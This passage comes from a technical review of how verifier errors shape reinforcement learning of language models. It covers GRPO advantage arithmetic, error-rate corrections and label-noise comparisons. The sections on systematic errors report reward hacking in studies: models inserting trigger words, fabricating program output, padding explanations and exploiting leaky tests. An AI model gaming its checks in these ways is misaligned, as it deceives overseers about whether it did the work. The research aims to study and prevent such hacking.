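8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 8 / 4.71 = 1.70

For verifier errors, eight answers carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Larger groups would hardly help. At the same correlation (0.53), a group of 32 is equivalent to 1.84 independent answers, and no group size gets beyond 1 / 0.53 = 1.89.

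The clustering depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was about zero for answers with units, 0.09 for stray whitespace, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of one checker's failures in the earlier audit, so the most frequent errors aren't necessarily the ones that cluster.

However, shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, as Xin acknowledges. Suppose the verifier makes no errors on half of the problems and misjudges each answer to the rest with probability 0.5. Its errors on any one problem are then independent, yet the correlation across all problems is 0.33 because the error rate differs between problems.

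Another limitation is that Xin computed the correlation from rule-based verdicts and reference answers, not from human judgments of which verdicts were wrong, although human annotators labelled a separate sample of 5,556 answers. If some of the counted errors were correct rejections of wrong answers, problem difficulty would raise the correlation further. The data are also mathematical answers, not agent runs. An agent's runs of one task can take quite different routes, so the verifier's errors on them might cluster less.

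Clustering alone doesn't push the model in a wrong direction either. If the verifier wrongly gives 0 to all eight runs, the group drops out of the update. Xin suggests that clustered errors may act mainly by removing groups in this way. In about 65% of the groups, every run received the same reward, while switching between rule-based checkers reversed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The study therefore supports the claim that averaging within a group does not remove verifier errors. An error teaches the wrong behaviour only if it also favours some runs over others in the same group, and does so in one group after another.

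### The model produces the runs

In reinforcement learning, when a verifier passes a run that failed the task and rejects most of the others in its group, training makes similar runs more likely in the next batch. The verifier passes these too, so the share of runs it wrongly passes can grow. Wrong labels in supervised learning don't multiply this way, because a model that has learned from one does not create more of them.

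A model can also learn to avoid a defect. If a verifier fails every answer that ends with a full stop, the model can learn to leave the full stop out, provided that some of its answers already do. Gupta and Joshi treat this as the practical difference between systematic and random errors, since a model can learn to trigger or avoid only the systematic ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, while systematic false positives made it stall or collapse, depending on what triggered them.

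The model's influence is limited because the developer chooses the tasks and training can't reinforce a behaviour the model never tries. Even a behaviour it does try may earn no more reward than the alternatives, as with the duplicate request in the dinner task. The premise implies only that training can increase the number of errors. Whether it does depends on which runs the model produces and how their rewards compare.

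The same verifier can do less harm when it only selects from finished runs. *No Free Checker* argues that if robots produced the candidate runs without access to the score, errors in selecting training data average out over the collection. That seems too optimistic for a systematic error, because a filter with a missing check will pass every run that only that check would have rejected. But the filter can pass only as many of these runs as the collection contains.

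### Labels that behave like verifier defects

Label errors are not always random, and the systematic ones test the contrast more severely.

Some labelling errors depend on the features of the example. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) concludes that the effect of label errors depends on how they are distributed over the features. It considers a model that predicts cancer from biomarkers but learns from diagnoses that may be wrong. Random misdiagnoses can cancel out, but if doctors miss every cancer with a certain biomarker pattern, the model will learn that patients with this pattern are healthy, and more data from the same doctors won't help. These errors are still wrong labels on individual records, but they repeat and do not average out, like the errors caused by a verifier's blind spot.

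Such errors can also occur in both training and test data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test data of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious examples, and five crowd workers checked each example chosen for review. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%. In the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. Most errors were systematic. For instance, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

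Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image classifiers on the mislabelled ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a correct label. NASNet-large ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last place to first. Part of this reversal is arithmetic, because a prediction cannot match both the wrong and the right label. But it also suggests that the larger models had learned the labellers' mistakes, which counted as accuracy on the benchmark. The researchers could not tell whether the models had learned these mistakes from the training labels or because developers had tuned them to the validation set. The mislabelled images were so few that removing them from the full validation set left the ranking largely unchanged.

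A model can learn a shortcut from a dataset even when all of the labels are right. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers had received a sentence and written three more: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. For "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the false sentence was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Workers often used negation in the false sentences and often added a purpose in the ones that might be true.

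A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair chose the right category in 67% of cases, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common category. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three full models, which scored 85% to 87% on the whole test set but 69% to 73% on the examples that this classifier got wrong. The models had relied partly on the workers' habits, and the ordinary test score did not reveal this because the same habits had shaped the test data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found such artefacts in data written by language models instead of workers.

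These shortcuts come close to reward hacking, since a model scores well without doing the intended work and the evaluation doesn't reveal it. But the SNLI classifier only predicts the labels of sentences that other people wrote, and it can't add a "not" to a sentence to make its label "contradiction". An agent's score, by contrast, depends on its own actions.

### When a label becomes part of the scoring

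The contrast is less clear in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where raters' choices train the reward model. If a few raters choose carelessly, their errors may cancel. But if most raters prefer the longer answer even when it is worse, the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher. The bias in the labels is then a defect in the scoring function and affects every new answer it scores. The language model can exploit this defect by writing longer answers.

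The evidence on this is indirect. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in preference-based reinforcement learning in which errors that depended on an answer's features made a method designed to withstand noise perform much worse, though only in some settings. They also cite a study that planted eight biases in AI judges and used the judges' scores as rewards. Training exploited six of the biases.

The other overlap is a wrong reference answer. It is a labelling error because it is a wrong target attached to one record, and it is a verifier defect because the verifier compares every run of the task with it. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports such cases in command-line tasks, where correct solutions earned 0 because the reference was wrong.

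A verifier defect isn't always worse than a wrong label. In supervised fine-tuning, a wrong demonstration pulls the model towards the wrong response in every pass. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer of 42 rewards that answer only if the model gives it. If none of the eight runs does, all eight score 0 and the task has no effect on the update, so the only harm is the lost chance to learn from it.

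Wrong references do more damage when they match mistakes that the model makes. Zhu and Kang, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, took wrong answers from a model and used them as references. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Even then the model had no general trick to learn, because the wrong answer to one problem seldom helps with the next, whereas a missing check shared by 50 tasks can reward the same trick in all of them.

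### What is left of the contrast

Much of the contrast is therefore a matter of degree. Label errors can affect thousands of records and distort both the training and test data, and when they follow a pattern they may not cancel out. A verifier defect can be confined to a single task.

The remaining difference comes from the training loop. The agent can cause a verifier error by acting in a certain way, and because it controls part of its own training data, a behaviour that earns an undeserved reward can become more common. Using a defective verifier once, to filter a fixed collection of runs for supervised fine-tuning, produces something close to a dataset with systematic label errors. But if the same verifier supplies the rewards during reinforcement learning, the number of errors depends on what the model learns to do.

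## Why random scoring errors mostly slow learning

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning works well with an imperfect verifier comes from experiments with random errors. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the run succeeded, but not on the task or anything else the agent did, so the model can't learn to trigger it.

### How much of the signal survives

Let p be the false-positive rate and q the false-negative rate. A failed run (T = 0) then scores p on average, and a successful run (T = 1) scores 1 − q. One formula for the verifier's score V covers both:

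expected V = p + (1 − p − q) × T

GRPO then subtracts the group's average score. If a share s of the runs succeed, that average is expected to be p + (1 − p − q) × s, and the subtraction leaves

(1 − p − q) × (T − s)

The p cancels because it raises the expected score of every run by the same amount. A faultless verifier would have given T − s, so random errors multiply the expected signal by 1 − p − q. Statisticians call this factor Youden's index, or J. It is the pass rate of successful runs minus the pass rate of failed runs. J is 1 for a faultless verifier, 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often, and negative for one that passes failures more often.

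Suppose a verifier passes 10% of failed runs (p = 0.1) and rejects 20% of successful ones (q = 0.2), so J is 0.7. If a quarter of the runs succeed, the average reward is 0.8 for successful runs, 0.1 for failed runs and 0.275 for the whole group. Subtracting the group average gives +0.525 for successful runs and −0.175 for failed ones. A faultless verifier would have given +0.75 and −0.25, so the errors shrink both values to 70% of what they should be, which matches J.

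GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and Gupta and Joshi point out that this adds a further factor. In a large group where a quarter of the runs succeed, the gap between the advantages of successes and failures falls from 2.31 to 1.57, a loss of 32%. If only 2% succeed, it falls from 7.14 to 2.20, a loss of 69%. Out of 1,000 such runs, the verifier passes 16 successes and 98 failures, so a pass is weak evidence of success. On very easy tasks, a rejection is weak evidence of failure, because most of the runs that the verifier rejects are correct.

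### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this calculation into a prediction about a whole training run. They divide a model's answers to a problem into right and wrong ones and follow the share of wrong answers, b. In the simplest version of their theory,

rate of change of b = −η × (J / σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's scores. As long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, b falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is 0, b only drifts by chance. If J is negative, b rises towards 1 and performance collapses. A model that never succeeds stays where it is, since training has no right answer to reinforce.

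The theory also predicts that as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per group. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of them at random, independently for each attempt. They ran each configuration five times, for 1,410 steps per run, and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

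| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as predicted, but part of the collapse at J = −0.1 may have another cause. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, and their software gave 0 to any answer that exceeded the length limit. The experiment also doesn't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same performance as clean training, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

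At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, which the division by σ can explain. With a success rate of 12.8%, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 when all errors are false negatives and 0.68 when all are false positives. The order reverses once the model solves more than half of its problems, so which error is more harmful depends on how difficult the tasks are for the model, even if both errors are random.

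### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. Their backward correction solves the formula for the expected score to recover the true reward:

corrected reward = (V − p) / (1 − p − q)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the corrected reward is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 for a pass and −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14 for a rejection. A successful run passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, which is the true reward for success. A failed run passes 10% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which is the true reward for failure.

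This method requires knowing both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small. If p and q are both 0.45, J is 0.1, and the corrected reward is 5.5 for a pass and −4.5 for a rejection. These rewards are still correct on average, but a single verdict can move the model a long way in the wrong direction.

The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate, q. It replaces the advantage with a weight of q for a run that passes and q − 1 for a run that the verifier rejects. If q is 0.2 and the false-positive rate is 0.1, a successful run has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a failed run has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, training only pushes the model away from failures. Since the probabilities of all runs add up to 1, this also makes successes more likely, and the expected update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect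 verifier.

Cai and colleagues estimate q during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model and counting how many rejections it overturns. They assume every answer the rule-based checker accepts is correct. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel it. They therefore put the corrected values directly into the update in place of the usual advantages.

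Both corrections assume that p and q are the same for every task and every answer. They also assume that the verdict depends on whether the answer is right, but not otherwise on how the model produced it. Natarajan and colleagues made essentially the same assumption about wrong labels.

With a real rule-based checker for mathematics, the forward correction improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points across four models. Cai and colleagues also tested errors that broke their assumption. They set the false-positive rate to 20% and the false-negative rate to 5% for answers in safe formats and 45% for answers in risky ones. J was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), yet uncorrected training reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. So a positive J doesn't guarantee progress when the error rates depend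 on what the model writes, but an approximate correction can still help a lot.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. No one has published a test of either correction against false positives that the model can learn to trigger.

### Evidence that models tolerate errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* corrupted test results on coding tasks and found small losses at moderate error rates. The study trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and inverted the results of a whole group at once. At error rates of 5% to 20%, the average reward on 90 other problems stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with clean training. The loss was about two points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially from 40%. Larger losses are possible because the study used so few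 test problems and training runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Whole-group inversion is a mild kind of corruption. It changes every reward r in a group to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of each advantage A without changing its size. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A. At p = 20%, the average advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size.

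Errors on individual runs reduce reward more than errors on whole groups at the same rate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the best reward was 0.900 with clean verdicts, 0.891 when 10% of groups were inverted, and 0.864 when 10% of individual runs were inverted, though the last figure comes from only two training runs. Individual errors probably do more harm because they create score differences in groups that should have none. If all eight runs in a group succeed, their scores are equal and the group should have no effect on the update. Inverting the whole group keeps the scores equal. But if each run has a 10% chance of inversion, the scores differ in 57% of such groups, and if only one run is wrongly rejected, it receives an advantage of −2.65.

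Mathematics experiments seem to show even more tolerance. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems. For each problem, they reversed the verdicts on all four answers with a fixed probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of the verdicts reversed, where J is only 0.2. Training failed at 50%, where J is 0.

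However, the model may have needed little information from the verifier. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answers. Accuracy still reached 70.21% before declining as the model's reasoning became too long to finish. They conclude that training mostly brought out reasoning abilities the model already had. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, although J was 0.4 and the errors should only have slowed learning according to the theory.

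Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim that training tolerates verifier errors, in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They studied medical, legal and financial questions, where a language model judges each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They trained Qwen3 models with different judges and had three expensive frontier models grade the results. Models trained with the inexpensive judge Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models.

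This evidence is useful for choosing a judge, but it doesn't show that verifier errors are harmless. Plesner and colleagues never used the frontier models as training judges, so they can't say how much better training with those models would have been. Training with a weak judge, LFM2 24B, left the smallest Qwen3 model well below its untrained score. Agreement with the frontier models also didn't reliably predict the outcome. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B model trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok. The researchers measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and didn't track how each judge's errors changed during training.

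### Evidence that the gap remains

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power makes up for random scoring errors, as it should if they only slow learning. The study used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It injected false positives and false negatives into the scoring and increased the number of attempts per problem. The accuracy gap from these errors persisted, and each increase in attempts helped much less than the one before.

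This result weakens the practical advice to buy more compute, but it only partly tests Rad and colleagues' theory. More attempts per problem make the estimated update more precise but don't change J. In their equation, catching up takes more training steps. The GSM8K study also found that false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives did, the opposite of the result on Python problems. Dividing by σ would produce this reversal if the models already solved more than half of the GSM8K problems.

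More training steps may not be enough either. Many developers add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiment, but their theory covers it. With the penalty, training settles where this pull balances the pull of the reward. A smaller J weakens the pull of the reward, so the model settles closer to its original behaviour and its final accuracy is lower, however long training lasts.

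Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Random flips in the scores lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. The setup unusually omitted the standard limit on how far one update can change the model, which may explain part of the drop. In a short test, restoring the limit raised accuracy under noisy training by about 6 points.

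### When the error rates change during training

The prediction of slower learning assumes that error rates stay the same while the model changes. Experimenters who flip verdicts at random can keep the rates fixed because they set them. Rad and colleagues note that in practice the rates may drift as the model learns. Their equation would still give the direction of learning at each moment, but they tested it only with fixed rates.

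Real verifiers can violate the assumption. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That measurement didn't involve reinforcement learning, and verifier errors don't necessarily get worse as a model changes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on coding tasks whose tests actually missed some bugs. J was positive on average, and wrong solutions that passed did not become more common. But undeserved rewards were concentrated on a few tasks with poor tests, which the average didn't show.

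Suppose a verifier has one missing check and no other faults. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 succeed, 50 fail inside the blind spot and 450 fail in other ways. The verifier passes 50 of the 500 failures, so p is 0.1, q is 0 and J is 0.9. The 50 runs in the blind spot score 1, just like the successes, and the other 450 failures score 0. If training eliminates those 450 and the rest grow in proportion, 9% of the model's runs will be failures that the verifier passes, whereas the theory for random errors predicts that nearly all failures will disappear. All remaining failures are then in the blind spot, so p has risen from 0.1 to 1 and J has fallen from 0.9 to 0, even though the verifier is unchanged.

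## When training learns to trigger a systematic error

Failures in the blind spot can multiply faster than honest successes, although the last example assumed that the two grow in proportion. Whether the failures multiply faster depends on how the two compare within a group and on how often the model produces each.

### The feedback loop

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Two runs complete the task and score 1, two fail in a way the verifier misses and also score 1, and four fail and score 0. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so each run that scored 1 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each run that scored 0 gets −1. With a correct verifier, the two successful runs would have got +1.73 and the other six −0.58. The defect therefore makes training reinforce the two wrongly passed runs instead of discouraging them.

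The next batch will tend to contain more of both kinds of pass. Suppose the next group has three honest passes, three defective passes and two failures. The false-positive rate rises from 2 out of 6 runs that should have failed (33%) in the first group to 3 out of 5 (60%).

Eventually all eight runs may pass, four of them by triggering the verifier's error. The model then learns nothing from the group, because all the scores are equal. The average verifier reward is 1 and the average true reward is 0.5, and further training on this task can't reduce the difference.

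An honest attempt can receive less reward on average than a shortcut, even though an honest pass and a defective pass receive the same reward. If the four failures in the first group were honest attempts, then six runs were honest, and their average advantage was (2 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 6 = −0.33. The two shortcut runs averaged +1. On balance, training therefore lowers the probability of whatever the honest attempts have in common.

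Frequency matters too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the defective share of passing runs, q, will grow. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct run and that training follows the exact gradient, without sampling noise. Let h, g and n be the average directions in weight space that make defective passes, honest passes and rejected runs more likely. Then q grows if and only if

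(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The dot product is positive if the changes that favour honest passes over rejected runs also favour defective passes over honest ones. The term with q is never negative, and for fixed directions it increases with q, which expresses the feedback loop.

In a toy model with a separate parameter for each of the three kinds of run, the dot product is −1 and |h − g|² is 2. The defective share then grows only if q is above one half. Every pass earns the same reward, but the more frequent kind of pass is reinforced more often, so its share grows.

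In a language model, different runs share parameters, so the threshold can be lower. Moya and colleagues simulated a small model of this sort with three starting values of q. When q started at 0.1, the verifier reward and the true reward both rose. When it started at 0.3, the true reward rose and then fell, and when it started at 0.5, the true reward fell throughout.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the shortcut easy to find. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, and 30% of the demonstrations used to train the model beforehand took the shortcut.

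The loop doesn't require a language model. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a simple search tried answer templates for arithmetic questions, kept those that scored well and varied them. With a faulty verifier, the search ended with a reward of 0.967, but a stricter verifier passed only 15.4% of the same answers. When the stricter verifier provided the reward, the search ended with a reward of 0.762 and a pass rate of 76.2%. The pool of templates already contained wrong answers that the faulty verifier would pass, so the search only had to select them.

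### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a verifier for a task with exact answers, which let them measure the true reward throughout training. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At every step, each model made four attempts at each of 64 new problems.

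Some of the planted errors were random. Others made the verifier reject correct answers in a certain format, pass wrong answers that were close to the right one, or pass any answer that contained a certain word. The word triggers imitate a weakness of AI judges, whose verdicts a single token can sometimes change. The table shows success rates on 500 new problems.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
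| --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects right answers that contain a displayed LaTeX formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| passes wrong answers that are less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| passes any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
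| passes any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes besides normal learning. In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of clean training but ends up at a similar level. Random errors and the rejected format mostly had this effect, although when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model had not caught up by step 500. In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stalls well below the level of clean training. In a collapse, the true reward falls, and in these experiments it fell almost to zero.

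The plateaus come from groups in which every run passes. When the verifier tolerated near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then passed, and the model had little left to learn from. It kept its existing skills because getting close to the right answer still requires arithmetic.

The model trained with the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution. The model trained with "python" wrote a short program and, having no way to run it, made up the output. For the sum above, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637. This model could have added "python" to a correct solution, but training reinforces whole runs, and in the base model the word mostly came with code, so the code was reinforced too.

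### Predicting which trigger does the damage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a faultless verifier would give to the runs containing the trigger. Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and succeeds once. The true advantages are then +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. A word that appears in the success and in one failure has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58, while a word that appears only in failures has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

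They then tested about 60 three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that passed any answer containing it. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | to repeat the prompt instead of answering |
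| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | to solve the problem without using the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | to use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | to use the phrase in a normal solution |

Frequent phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers caused a collapse. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers died out, because correct answers also earned rewards and seldom contained them. Phrases that tended to appear in correct answers spread even if they were rare, because the rewards for those answers reinforced the phrases too. These phrases led to a plateau.

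Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a drop in performance that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat these as two separate factors, and the table shows why a product is too simple. The products for "Let me verify" and "add the first" are similar in size but opposite in sign (about −0.8 and +1.1 percentage points). "Let me verify" did almost no harm, while "add the first" caused a plateau.

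The number of errors doesn't predict the damage either. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, for instance only those that were too high. It made fewer errors at the start than the verifier with a two-sided tolerance but produced worse results, especially for OLMo. With a two-sided tolerance, the right answer is in the middle of the accepted range, so aiming for it is the safest way to pass. If the range extends only upwards, the right answer is at the bottom edge, so a model is more likely to pass if it aims slightly too high.

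### Why false negatives mostly delay learning

If a verifier's blind spot produces false positives, the model raises its reward by entering it. False negatives don't directly reward any wrong behaviour, and the model can raise its reward by moving to outputs that the verifier scores correctly.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than in the formatting experiment.

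If a verifier rejects everything from one subject area, however, the model has no way round the error and can't learn from those tasks. False negatives that the model can learn to avoid can also do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with a real rule-based checker led to a final score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected the checker's false negatives.

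### How often a trusted check has to step in

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this on one step in ten, errors that had caused a plateau mostly just delayed learning instead. The "python" error still caused a collapse, though more slowly, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step.

Even then, the models usually kept the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The defective verifier then passed everything and had no further influence, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. The false-positive rate still rose to 100%, and a developer who looked only at that rate would think the remedy had failed.

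The three outcomes also appeared with two other training algorithms, in repeated runs with three random seeds, and in a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. But every experiment used the same arithmetic task and errors that the researchers had planted, such as accepting any answer containing "python", which few developers would write into a verifier.

### Padded explanations

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) used defects that a developer might plausibly introduce. The paper's model explains the decisions of an access policy, a program that allows or blocks an action based on ten features such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all to work out exactly which features determined a decision.

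A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation covers.

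One of the defective verifiers measured only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and didn't penalize irrelevant ones. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three and five others. This verifier gives it the maximum score, but its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true reward is 0.55. An explanation that cites only two of the three has a true reward of 0.80, but the verifier gives it a lower score because those two features don't determine the decision.

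Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps and tested it on policies it had not seen. Its true reward started at 0.731 and rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs with the exact reward. With the sufficiency reward, the defective verifier's score was 0.940 at the end, while the true reward had fallen to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second run, where the true reward fell to 0.639. The explanations did not gain words, so a length penalty would not have caught the padding.

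A verifier that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision failed differently. It passed nearly every run, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. The true reward ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started.

Some inaccurate verifiers did no measurable harm. One used an outdated policy with a missing rule and gave scores that were much too low, yet the true reward reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. Its scores still ranked the explanations almost correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking within a group. A language-model judge also ranked them well enough, and training with it ended at a true reward of 0.865.

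The size of the damage is uncertain. In the original experiments, training on the sufficiency reward lowered true reward by 0.218 points compared with training on the exact reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with different software and hardware, the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096 points. It appeared in all ten runs and was clearly distinguishable from zero in seven. They couldn't explain why it was smaller. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

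### Leaky tests that did little harm

Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* provides the best evidence that training can tolerate a systematic false positive. The study used tests that developers train on, rather than planting errors. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, comes with about three tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per task, and these reject many programs that pass the original tests.

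Zhang trained two sets of models that differed only in which tests supplied the reward. Both used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. He preregistered the main hypotheses and the margin for a harmful effect.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stricter ones. But on 292 held-out tasks, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 95% upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5. Both sets of models were scored with the stricter tests, which if anything should have favoured the models trained on them.

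The share of rewarded runs that were false positives also did not measurably increase during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. In two other models, the share stayed flat (Llama-3.2-1B) or declined (deepseek-coder-1.3b).

The stricter tests had faults of their own, so many of these false positives were not real mistakes by the model. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and found that 47.57% were truly wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest failed for reasons including extra tests that rejected correct code, inputs the task did not allow, and time limits. The share of truly wrong programs was 45% for deepseek-coder and 63% for Llama, whose programs were audited less thoroughly. The original tests therefore did reward real bugs, but the 8.37 points overstate the undeserved reward.

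### Predicting the leaks before training

Zhang could predict fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code by measuring each task's leakiness. He had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that failed the stricter tests among those that passed the original ones. If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those 10 fail the stricter ones, the leakiness is 40%.

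A task's leakiness correlated strongly with the share of its rewarded training runs that were false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded runs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. In the two other models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

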